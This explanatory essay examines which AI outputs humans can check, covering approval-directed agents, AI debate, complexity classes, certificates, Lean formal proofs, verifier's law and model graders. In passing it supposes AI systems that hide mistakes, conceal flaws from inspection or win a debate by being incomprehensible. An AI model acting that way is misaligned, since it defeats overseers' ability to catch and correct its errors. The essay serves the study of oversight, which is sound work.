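# Which AI outputs can humans check? Producing, verifying and the limits of alignment by approval

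## What does it mean for a person to be able to check an AI's output?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the practical work relies on human judgement. A person reads an AI system's answer, plan or code and accepts or rejects it, and training shifts the system towards outputs that people accept. This works well where checking is easy, and many answers are much easier to check than to find. A finished crossword takes a minute to check and perhaps an evening to solve. Other answers are about as hard to check as to find, and people meet more of these as AI systems take on longer and more specialised work. This creates the problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is how a limited judge can supervise a more capable system. From here on, "judge" means the person, or the limited procedure standing in for a person, that accepts or rejects an output.

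### Approval as a definition

Some researchers use human approval both to train good behaviour and to define it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, illustrated this idea with an artificial agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this behaviour approval-directed and contrasts it with goal-directed behaviour, where an agent picks whatever will best bring about some outcome. The same idea can be applied to outputs in general. Under this approval-based definition, an output is aligned if and only if a specified judge would approve of it under specified conditions.

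Most of the time, nobody asks Hugh anything. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he had time to think, so someone must decide how much time to assume. Christiano is wary of very long reflection, because a person who thinks for an extremely long time may end up with different priorities. He prefers something like what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk on an ordinary day.

A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a motive to hide the mistake, whereas an approval-directed agent whose overseer is too bored to rate carefully should merely do listless work, which people will soon notice. Developers don't have to decide in advance what the agent should do in unforeseen circumstances, because it does what its overseer, Hugh, would then most approve of. Making the agent defer to its user also takes almost no extra work. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*,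 another statement of the proposal, describes an agent that considers dismantling its user's brain to learn from the contents. An approval-directed agent needs no special rule against this, because it only has to predict that the user would object. Christiano also hopes that developers can begin with simple agents and ordinary overseers and strengthen both together.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good the decisions are. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, even when other moves are better. The decisions also depend on Hugh's rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and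 a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.999 to 0.99, and Arthur takes it. Hugh can fix this problem by changing his scale. It is much harder to fix the problem if Hugh can't tell a good action from one that only looks good, because he would still give a rating and nothing about it would show that it was worthless.

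### A judge one can prove theorems about

Real overseers vary too much to model mathematically, so *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human with an arbitrary procedure H that runs in polynomial time. H reads a question q and an output x and returns a single bit, H(q, x), meaning yes or no. The output x may be a bare answer or an answer with supporting text.

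A procedure is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². At n = 100, n² is 10,000, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in ten microseconds. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them at the same n, which would take the same computer some 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle questions about thirty times longer with the n² procedure, but with the 2ⁿ procedure it could only increase n by about ten.

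Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by how the effort of answering them grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the questions that a procedure can answer in polynomial time without help, such as whether the items on a restaurant bill add up to the printed total.

NP contains the questions whose "yes" has a short proof that H can check in polynomial time. The answer to q is yes exactly when there is some x that H accepts as a proof, written H(q, x) = yes. The Computational Complexity blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of somebody at Meta wanting to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try. But if a machine names 300 people, a program can confirm the claim by looking up 44,850 pairs. Whether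 P equals NP is an open problem. If they were equal, every question with easily checked answers would also be easy to answer.

For problems in coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. One example is whether an insurance policy covers a house under every combination of the circumstances listed in its clauses. A single uncovered combination proves that the answer is "no", and anyone can check it against the wording. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it is a claim about all the combinations.

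PSPACE contains the questions that a procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go if the rules limit the number of turns. A program can explore every line of play, one after another, while storing little more than the current line, because it can reuse its memory. But it takes exponential time, because the number of lines is exponential. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" has a proof of up to exponential length. One example is whether three colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries distinct on a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries, where a one-page rule determines which countries are neighbours. The natural proof is the colouring itself, and just reading it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP.

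Much of what people want from AI systems fits none of these descriptions directly, because no formula defines the right answer. Theorists model such cases with an oracle, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but whose workings it cannot see. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use oracles in *How to Avoid Debate* to model human judgement or an outside database such as the web. Their example is a long legal contract drafted by a language model. Only an expert can judge whether a given passage is right, and each question to the expert costs money, so a good procedure checks the whole contract with far fewer questions than there are passages. A result relativizes if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. Many who work on oversight consider this property essential, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, which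 is that nobody knows what capabilities future systems will have.

A person can therefore have two roles in the mathematics, defining what is correct and checking outputs against that standard, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that in work such as that of Chen and colleagues, human judgements define what is correct and an efficient algorithm does the checking. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's own model, the person does the checking and sometimes gets it wrong. Christiano's Hugh has both roles, because his judgement after hours of thought sets the standard that his ratings have to match when he has only ten minutes.

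### Five senses of "can check"

In the simplest sense, a judge can check an output if they can read it and the question and reach the right verdict unaided within a fixed time. A judge may be able to check things they could never do. Irving and colleagues mention a robot that performs a backflip through controls too unnatural for a person to operate, but anyone watching can judge how well it went. The time allowed also matters. A lawyer with a week can check a contract that the same lawyer cannot check in ten minutes, and Chen and colleagues observe that reading a long contract carefully is too much work for a single training label.

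A judge can often check an answer quickly with the help of a certificate, which is extra text supplied with the answer. For example, the list of 300 names is a certificate for the claim that such a group exists. The judge doesn't need to trust the machine that wrote the certificate, but this works only if a short certificate exists and the machine can find it.

Questioning a machine goes further, because the judge can pick questions that the machine did not predict. The machine acts as a prover, a powerful but untrusted party that tries to convince the judge. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who reviews a conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random and checking it. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee holds whatever the machine outputs, but it is weak. With 200 requirements and a single conflict,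 an organiser who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding it must check 190 of them. Cleverer interactive proofs force a single false claim to produce errors in many places, so that a few random checks are likely to find one.

A judge may also use debate, in which two machines argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial-time judge can get right answers to every question in PSPACE this way, assuming both debaters play optimally. Similarly, a novice at Go who can count the score can see which of two masters won. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires the two machines to have equal abilities and one of them to be truthful. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also makes explicit that a method "reaches" PSPACE in the sense that its answers are correct once training has arrived at the optimum. A judge who cannot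 tell whether training has arrived there knows only that the answer is correct if it has, and so has not verified the answer. If one counts only what a polynomial-time judge can verify outright, debate reaches only NP.

Finally, there are outputs that a judge can't check by any of these means. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two machines argue over whether a coin landed heads, and the argument is useless if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. The same is true of any claim that rests on evidence the judge can't reach. There can also be too much evidence for a judge to check. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all, so the method saves no work.

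### Growth rates and human limits

A complexity class describes how effort grows as questions get longer without limit, but a person checking an output faces one question of one length. The classes therefore don't rank what people can do, with P for the things a person can check alone, NP for those that need a certificate, and so on upwards.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that a problem's complexity class doesn't determine whether a person can solve it. The standard hard problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT, a logic puzzle that might ask whether any guest list meets all of a set of clauses such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carla comes". The commenter can solve any such puzzle with fewer than ten clauses. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is a problem in P, but it would take a person about 32,000 years at one multiplication a second.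 Another comment notes that printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem is formally among the easiest tasks, because a program exists that simply contains the proof, but this doesn't explain how anyone would find that program. The Facebook question also moves into P if the group size is fixed at 300. A program can then try every group in fewer than n³⁰⁰ steps for n users, which is a fixed power of n, though it would never finish in practice.

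Theorists had long worked with the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method for SAT with three terms per clause needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a new algorithm from OpenAI whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found an elementary proof, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is no different from exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the two to differ, so the algorithm doesn't make any problem that people could actually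 pose easier to solve.

Problems that are hard in theory can also be manageable in practice. Vardi (2010) noted that industrial programs routinely solved SAT puzzles with over a million variables, although SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. Theorists' claims of hardness concern the worst puzzles of each length, which engineers seldom meet.

Zhang and colleagues remark that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can be hard for a person: comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, but a long proof read in one pass may exceed the reader's attention, knowledge or time. The procedure H never gets tired or misreads a line. A theorem about H therefore shows at most that a check is short enough to be worth attempting, and experiments are needed to find out how reliably people carry it out.

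The machine of unlimited power is just as much an idealisation. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that no AI system is likely to solve the worst cases of the hard problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE, if ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical device, as is widely believed. A system that appears to solve them has probably learned something about the cases that tend to arise in practice. An AI system's advantage over people would then lie mostly in knowing facts they have not learned, and a judge who is short of facts needs different help from one who is short of computing time. Irving and colleagues met the same distinction when designing their first experiment. Few machines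 could out-think a judge in 2018, so the researchers gave the debaters a whole picture and let the judge see only a few of its pixels.

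## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Checking is much easier than finding when an answer comes with a certificate that a judge can go through quickly. Factoring whole numbers is the standard example. To find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, a person who knows no faster method divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. To check the answer, the person multiplies 83 by 97 once. Adding two digits to the number makes the multiplication only a little longer but means roughly ten times as many primes to try.

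### Factoring RSA-896

RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number for testing the strength of RSA encryption. Anyone who knows the two primes behind such a number can decrypt messages that rely on it, according to Scientific American. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it, using the company's AI model, Claude, to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 30 years of work for a single GPU (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Weis used idle machines, and his was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

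Checking the factorization of RSA-896 takes one multiplication. Weis (2026) prints the two factors in *RSA-896*, and each has 135 digits. Multiplying them by hand would take 18,225 single-digit products, or about five hours at one a second, plus many additions. A computer does it in microseconds. Readers can check the last three digits themselves. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A mismatch would have refuted the claim, but a match in three digits proves very little.

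Nobody has to trust Weis, Claude or the factoring software to accept this result, because the product of the factors is the same however he found them.

### Proving "yes" and proving "no"

Often, a short certificate is known for only one of the two possible answers. In a SAT-style guest-list puzzle with 40 guests, a list that satisfies every clause is its own proof, and the judge can check it clause by clause. If no list works, there are about 1.1 trillion lists to rule out. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as when one clause requires Ann and another forbids her, but nobody knows a form of short proof that covers every unsolvable puzzle. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

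The judge therefore learns much more from a working list than from a report that no list exists. A working list settles the question even if it comes from a hostile machine. After a negative report, there may be no list, or the machine may have given up early or be withholding one. Security reviews have the same problem. An AI system that reports a flaw in a program can demonstrate it by making the program crash, but a report of no flaws is evidence only that the system's search found none.

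Claims that something is the best have the same weakness, because they mean that nothing better exists. Suppose an AI system plans a round trip through 20 towns. A judge can confirm its length by adding 20 distances. To confirm that it is the shortest, the judge would have to know that none of the other roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips is shorter, and there is no known short proof of that in general. One shorter trip would be enough to refute the claim. People can sometimes avoid the difficulty by asking instead for a route under 900 kilometres, which anyone can check and which is just as useful for many purposes.

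### Questions with short proofs on both sides

Some claims that a solution is the best possible have short proofs. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions linear programming, which means maximising a total within fixed limits, when the total and the resources used change in proportion to the amounts chosen. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on a loaf and £5 on a cake. A loaf takes one kilo of flour and a cake takes two, each takes one oven slot, and the bakery has 100 kilos of flour and 70 slots. A computer's plan to make 40 loaves and 30 cakes would earn £270.

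To prove that no plan earns more, the computer supplies two weights, 2 for flour and 1 for oven slots. Twice the flour plus the slots comes to 3 for each loaf and 5 for each cake, the same as their earnings in pounds. Since the flour can't exceed 100 kilos or the slots 70, the earnings can't exceed 2 × 100 + 70 = 270 pounds. Every linear program with a best solution has weights like these. They aren't guaranteed to exist when the choices must be all-or-nothing, as in a round trip, where each road is either on the route or off it.

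Factoring questions also have short proofs for both yes and no answers. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 has a prime factor below 50. If it did, the factor would prove it. It doesn't, and the proof is the full factorisation, 83 × 97, along with evidence that 83 and 97 are prime. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so 8,051 has no other prime factors.

That evidence can also be short. The blog post mentions Pratt certificates, which use remainders to prove that a number is prime. The certificate for 7 can use the first six powers of 3, which are 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729. Dividing them by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Every remainder from 1 to 6 has appeared by the time the sequence reaches 1, which can only happen when the divisor is prime. With 9, a sequence that reaches 1 can never include 3 or 6, because they share a factor with 9.

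Nobody could list all the remainders for a 135-digit prime p, so the certificate gives the prime factors of p − 1 instead. The judge tests one power for each factor to rule out a shorter cycle. For 7, the factors are 2 and 3, and the powers to test are 3³ and 3², which leave remainders 6 and 2. Neither is 1, so the cycle has its full length of six. The prime factors of p − 1 need certificates of their own, but the numbers shrink quickly. Computers can now also test whether a number is prime in polynomial time without a certificate.

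Questions like these lie in both NP and coNP, and they suit a sceptical judge especially well. The right answer, whether yes or no, always has a short proof, so the judge can reject any answer that comes without one. Finding the proof may still take a great deal of computation, as it did for RSA-896.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, and a computer can check it if somebody spells out every step. The most widely used system for this in AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs. Its chief architect, Leo de Moura, stresses in *Lean* (2026) that the part people have to trust, called the kernel, is small, and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

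A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof step by step, confirming that each rule's conditions hold and that the final step yields the theorem exactly as stated. For example, if a step applies the rule that the square of an even number is even, the proof must also show that the number in question is even. The kernel rejects a proof with any gap. It doesn't matter where the proof came from, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and submit only the one that works.

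People can use the proof checker Lean to confirm arguments they don't fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to a Lean presentation (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating it.

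The kernel can't confirm that the formal theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because Lean would accept the proof. For example, a theorem about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true because there are no such numbers.

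An expert can easily spot such slips in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician behind Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable evidence, because the theorem would be false, and so unprovable, if the list left out a real group. But if the theorem says only that every such group is on the list, it could still be proved with a spurious extra entry, which might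 go unnoticed.

A reader also has to look for shortcuts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points to files that add their own axioms, which are assumed without proof, and to placeholders that stand in for missing proofs. A simple command lists the axioms behind a theorem. The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, an invalid "disproof" of a famous conjecture, written with AI assistance, exposed one that let a false theorem through. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference (2026), a separate checking program did not have the bug, which is a good reason to run more than one checker.

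### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, having given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Only part of the work had formal proofs, and about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. In August OpenAI had released only ten results, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

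OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but a human reader can easily miss a wrong sign. We can't infer much from one day of scrutiny about how many errors remain in the other manuscripts without code.

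A paper with Lean code may also claim more than the code proves. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture. There was a similar gap in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and a public build report records that Lean accepted the proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many, which is more than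 that proof shows.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts welcome the prospect of large-scale formalisation but warn against doing it as fast as possible. They expect a badly run effort to waste resources at best and more probably to do lasting damage.

### Does formal proof only move the problem?

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that formal verification reduces the difficulty of checking advanced AI systems but doesn't remove it. People still have to understand what the tools do and make sure that the inputs are well specified. If an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof, a person who can't read the theorem gains very little from having the proof checked.

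The objection is correct, but people often have much less to check when they read the statement instead of the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. The theorem fits on one line. Even for the finite simple groups, the 5,600 lines of definitions are far fewer than the 250,000 lines of code that the statement's file imports. A statement doesn't get longer when its proof gets harder, so people don't have to read more as machines produce longer proofs. Formal proof helps much less when the statement is nearly as complicated as the work it describes, which can happen with software, and it doesn't help at all when nobody can write down what a good answer is.

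Marro and colleagues propose a different kind of certificate for such cases, which proves an answer wrong. A judge may be unable to confirm a 50-page proof but can still check an objection to one step, a failed test or a counterexample. They call a subject "witness-admitting" if small pieces of evidence like these can expose wrong answers. In their procedure, AI models write questions, answer them and attack one another's answers. A panel of models rules on each objection, and people decide when the panel is split. A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check, so a model can't win by being incomprehensible.

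As with the shortest round trip, this check can show that an answer is wrong, here through an objection that the judge confirms, but not that it is right. An answer that survives has only withstood these particular critics within the time allowed. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and define correctness relative to the critics, the judge and the budget.

### Cheap checks and training

How easily people can check the results of a task also affects how well AI systems learn it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scores well, so each attempt needs a score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argued more generally that how easily developers can train AI on a task is "proportional" to how easily the results can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and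 easy to verify. He called this claim verifier's law.

Wei gave five conditions. People must agree on what a good solution is, a check must take seconds, many checks must be able to run at once, the result must closely track the solution's real quality, and the scores should rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Factoring meets the first four but fails the last, because a number close to a factor scores no better than any other wrong answer. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one is Wei's example of a task that meets all five, since valid packings can be compared by size. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the better ones, worked on problems of this kind. Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests.

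Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has since solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark has trouble becoming popular if it fails the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks and provide little evidence of how AI does on them. The word "proportional" is also more precise than the claim supports, because Wei doesn't offer a measure of verifiability.

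Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits Wei's claim, but open-ended research is also longer and messier than most benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that the difficulty of checking caused the failure. Kapoor et al. describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

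### Using a model as the checker

If people can't check enough answers, another AI model could check them. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are a natural test, because a proof can match the answer key even when some of its steps are wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58 per cent correct.

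Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. They scored each model by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that accepts everything gets 50 per cent. GPT-5 did best with 86.5 per cent, and GPT-4.1 got 56.2. The weaker models failed mainly by approving almost everything. Two of GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. Training another model to get approval from a checker like that would reward wrong steps nearly as often as correct ones.

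Claude Sonnet 4 was better at checking solutions than at writing them. It wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing scores about 50 per cent when checking and close to zero when solving. Judging whether a solution is correct is also easier than finding the mistake in it. When models had to name the first wrong step, even GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell to 70.6 per cent.

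In 2026, Marro and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of eight models, they estimated how well it answers questions and how well it writes hard questions and finds errors in other models' answers. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between its answering strength and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal and about 73 per cent when the model's strength is one unit higher. The rankings held up when weaker models replaced the human judges, which suggests that judging single objections does not take a judge as strong as the models under test. The second strength combines writing questions with finding errors, so it doesn't measure checking alone.

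Human checking was slow even in the olympiad study. Grading 200 solutions took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review. The graders had the official solutions to refer to, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution.

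## When is checking an answer as hard as finding it, or harder?

Checking is easier than finding in factoring and formal proof, but not in general. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is generally easier because they generalize from problems in NP, which are defined as those where a "yes" can be checked quickly.

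### Why no program can tell whether every program stops

Suppose a program, D, could read the text of any program and an input, and always determine correctly whether the program would stop on that input. Anyone could then use D to build another program, C. When C receives the text of a program, it runs D to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If D answers that the program would stop, C loops forever. If D answers that the program would run forever, C stops.

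When C runs on its own text, it loops forever if D's answer is that C stops, and it stops if D's answer is that C runs forever. D is wrong either way, so nobody can write a D that is always right.

The proof assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that runs without outside input for more steps than there are states must be repeating itself and will never stop. This gives a correct test, but it is useless in practice, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states.

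In Wentworth's example, the producer chooses which program to write, while the judge has to assess whatever program the producer writes. One commenter replied that if both work on the same question, checking can't in principle be harder than finding, because the judge can always ignore the supplied proof and use the producer's method to find one. But the judge has to be able to run that method. A person can't carry out a language model's search by hand, so they may be unable to check an answer that the model found with little computation.

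A judge can also reject outputs that are hard to check and ask for ones that are easier. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that might be 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that stops can insist on one that comes with a proof that it stops. One example is the ancient method for finding the largest number that divides two whole numbers. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, which leaves 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The remainder gets smaller at every step and can't fall below zero, which proves that the method stops whatever whole numbers it starts from.

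Another program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232, and the program stops after 111 steps. The number doesn't shrink steadily, so the same proof won't work, and the judge can send the program back.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends that systems such as self-driving cars provide, with each decision, a proof that it obeys a written safety rule, such as a minimum stopping distance. Nobody would then need a checker that recognises every safe decision.

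A judge who accepts only programs proved to stop on every input will reject some good ones, because in any reliable proof system some programs that always stop have no proof that they do. This does little harm when plenty of good programs do have proofs. The rule protects the judge only if it demands an actual proof, because someone can design a program that seems obviously to stop but doesn't.

### Claims about every case

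To show that code has no flaw, a tester must rule out a failure on every possible input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test. One wrong sum would refute the claim that the function is correct, just as one working guest list would refute the claim that none works. Sometimes a proof covers every case at once, as the weights for flour and oven slots covered every baking plan, but the tester can't count on finding one.

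Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no general method can replace such proofs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can sort all programs correctly by that behavior. A checker can easily tell whether a program is longer than 100 lines, because that depends only on the program's text, but no checker can tell whether any given program ever prints the user's password. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program P stops. One would write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P stops, and no program can determine that for every P.

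The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker could approve a program only if it has no access to the password. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones.

How much this matters depends on how many missed flaws are tolerable. In the discussion of Wentworth's example, one side argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side answered that if writers faced the same penalty for their errors, nobody would be competent to write a paper either. On this view, people can hand work to a machine as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. That may be enough when the judge can reject bad work and try again, but not when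 a single missed flaw would be a disaster.

### Questions that no algorithm settles

Some questions that sound much simpler than "is this code safe?" also can't be answered by any general method. One is whether unlimited copies of a given set of square tiles with coloured edges could cover an infinite floor, without turning any tile, so that touching edges always match. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm answers this for every set of tiles. If the tiles can't cover the floor, they fail on some finite square, and a computer that tries larger and larger squares will eventually find it. If they can cover it in a repeating pattern, the computer can find the repeating block. But some sets cover the floor only in patterns that never repeat, and on those the computer may keep searching forever.

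A faster computer would eventually break a weak code or find the best round trip, but no method can handle every set of tiles, however fast the computer. A mathematician may still find a proof about one particular set, and the judge can check that proof like any other.

### Facts the judge never sees

In the coin example from Irving and colleagues, whoever flipped the coin can see the answer, but the judge couldn't work it out with any amount of computing. Irving and colleagues do allow for a judge who sees only a little of a large body of evidence, such as part of a web page or a small region of a ten-gigapixel photograph, with the debaters choosing what to reveal. But they require that whatever the debaters reveal be genuine, since a fake photograph of the coin would help the judge no more than having no photograph.

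Wentworth gives two cases in the comments on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). In the first, he reads a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO plays a certain role in inflammation after skull surgery. He can look for careless statistics or badly faked data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell him whether the result is right. In the second, he builds a backup connector, one of 100 parts made by different workers for an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, he can't tell whether he did his job, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself. Better reasoning wouldn't help much in either case, because someone would have to repeat the experiment or take the product apart.

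### Answers with no written criterion

Wentworth also wants to buy the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a test that only the best one would pass. His stated preferences and his past purchases both differ from what he values in the long run, so even a test containing a perfect simulation of him wouldn't reliably identify it. Even if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

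He concludes that the problem lies outside NP. Another commenter objects that he is using "problem" in two senses. Counting how many guest lists satisfy a set of clauses is probably harder than anything in NP, but the task is clearly defined, and a program that tries every list will eventually finish. Nobody can describe even a slow program for choosing the refrigerator. Given a formula that scored refrigerators correctly, a computer could easily choose among the few dozen in the shop. The objection seems right, and it makes Wentworth's example more troubling. The difficulty is in defining a good choice, and theorems about computing power don't help with that.

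Software falls in between. Formal tools can in principle check a contractor's code, but Wentworth expects that stating what he wants in the tools' language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

A judge who has a written criterion and can see the whole output may still fail, because a producer can hide a flaw in code or a long argument so well that no feasible inspection finds it.

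### Could people evaluate AI-written alignment research?

These limits matter for a plan, pursued by several AI developers, to have AI systems do much of the research on aligning their successors. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed it in 2022. He argued that people need only align a system good enough to make more progress on alignment than they can. His argument relied on evaluation being easier than generation, which he called a very general principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that it holds for alignment research too.

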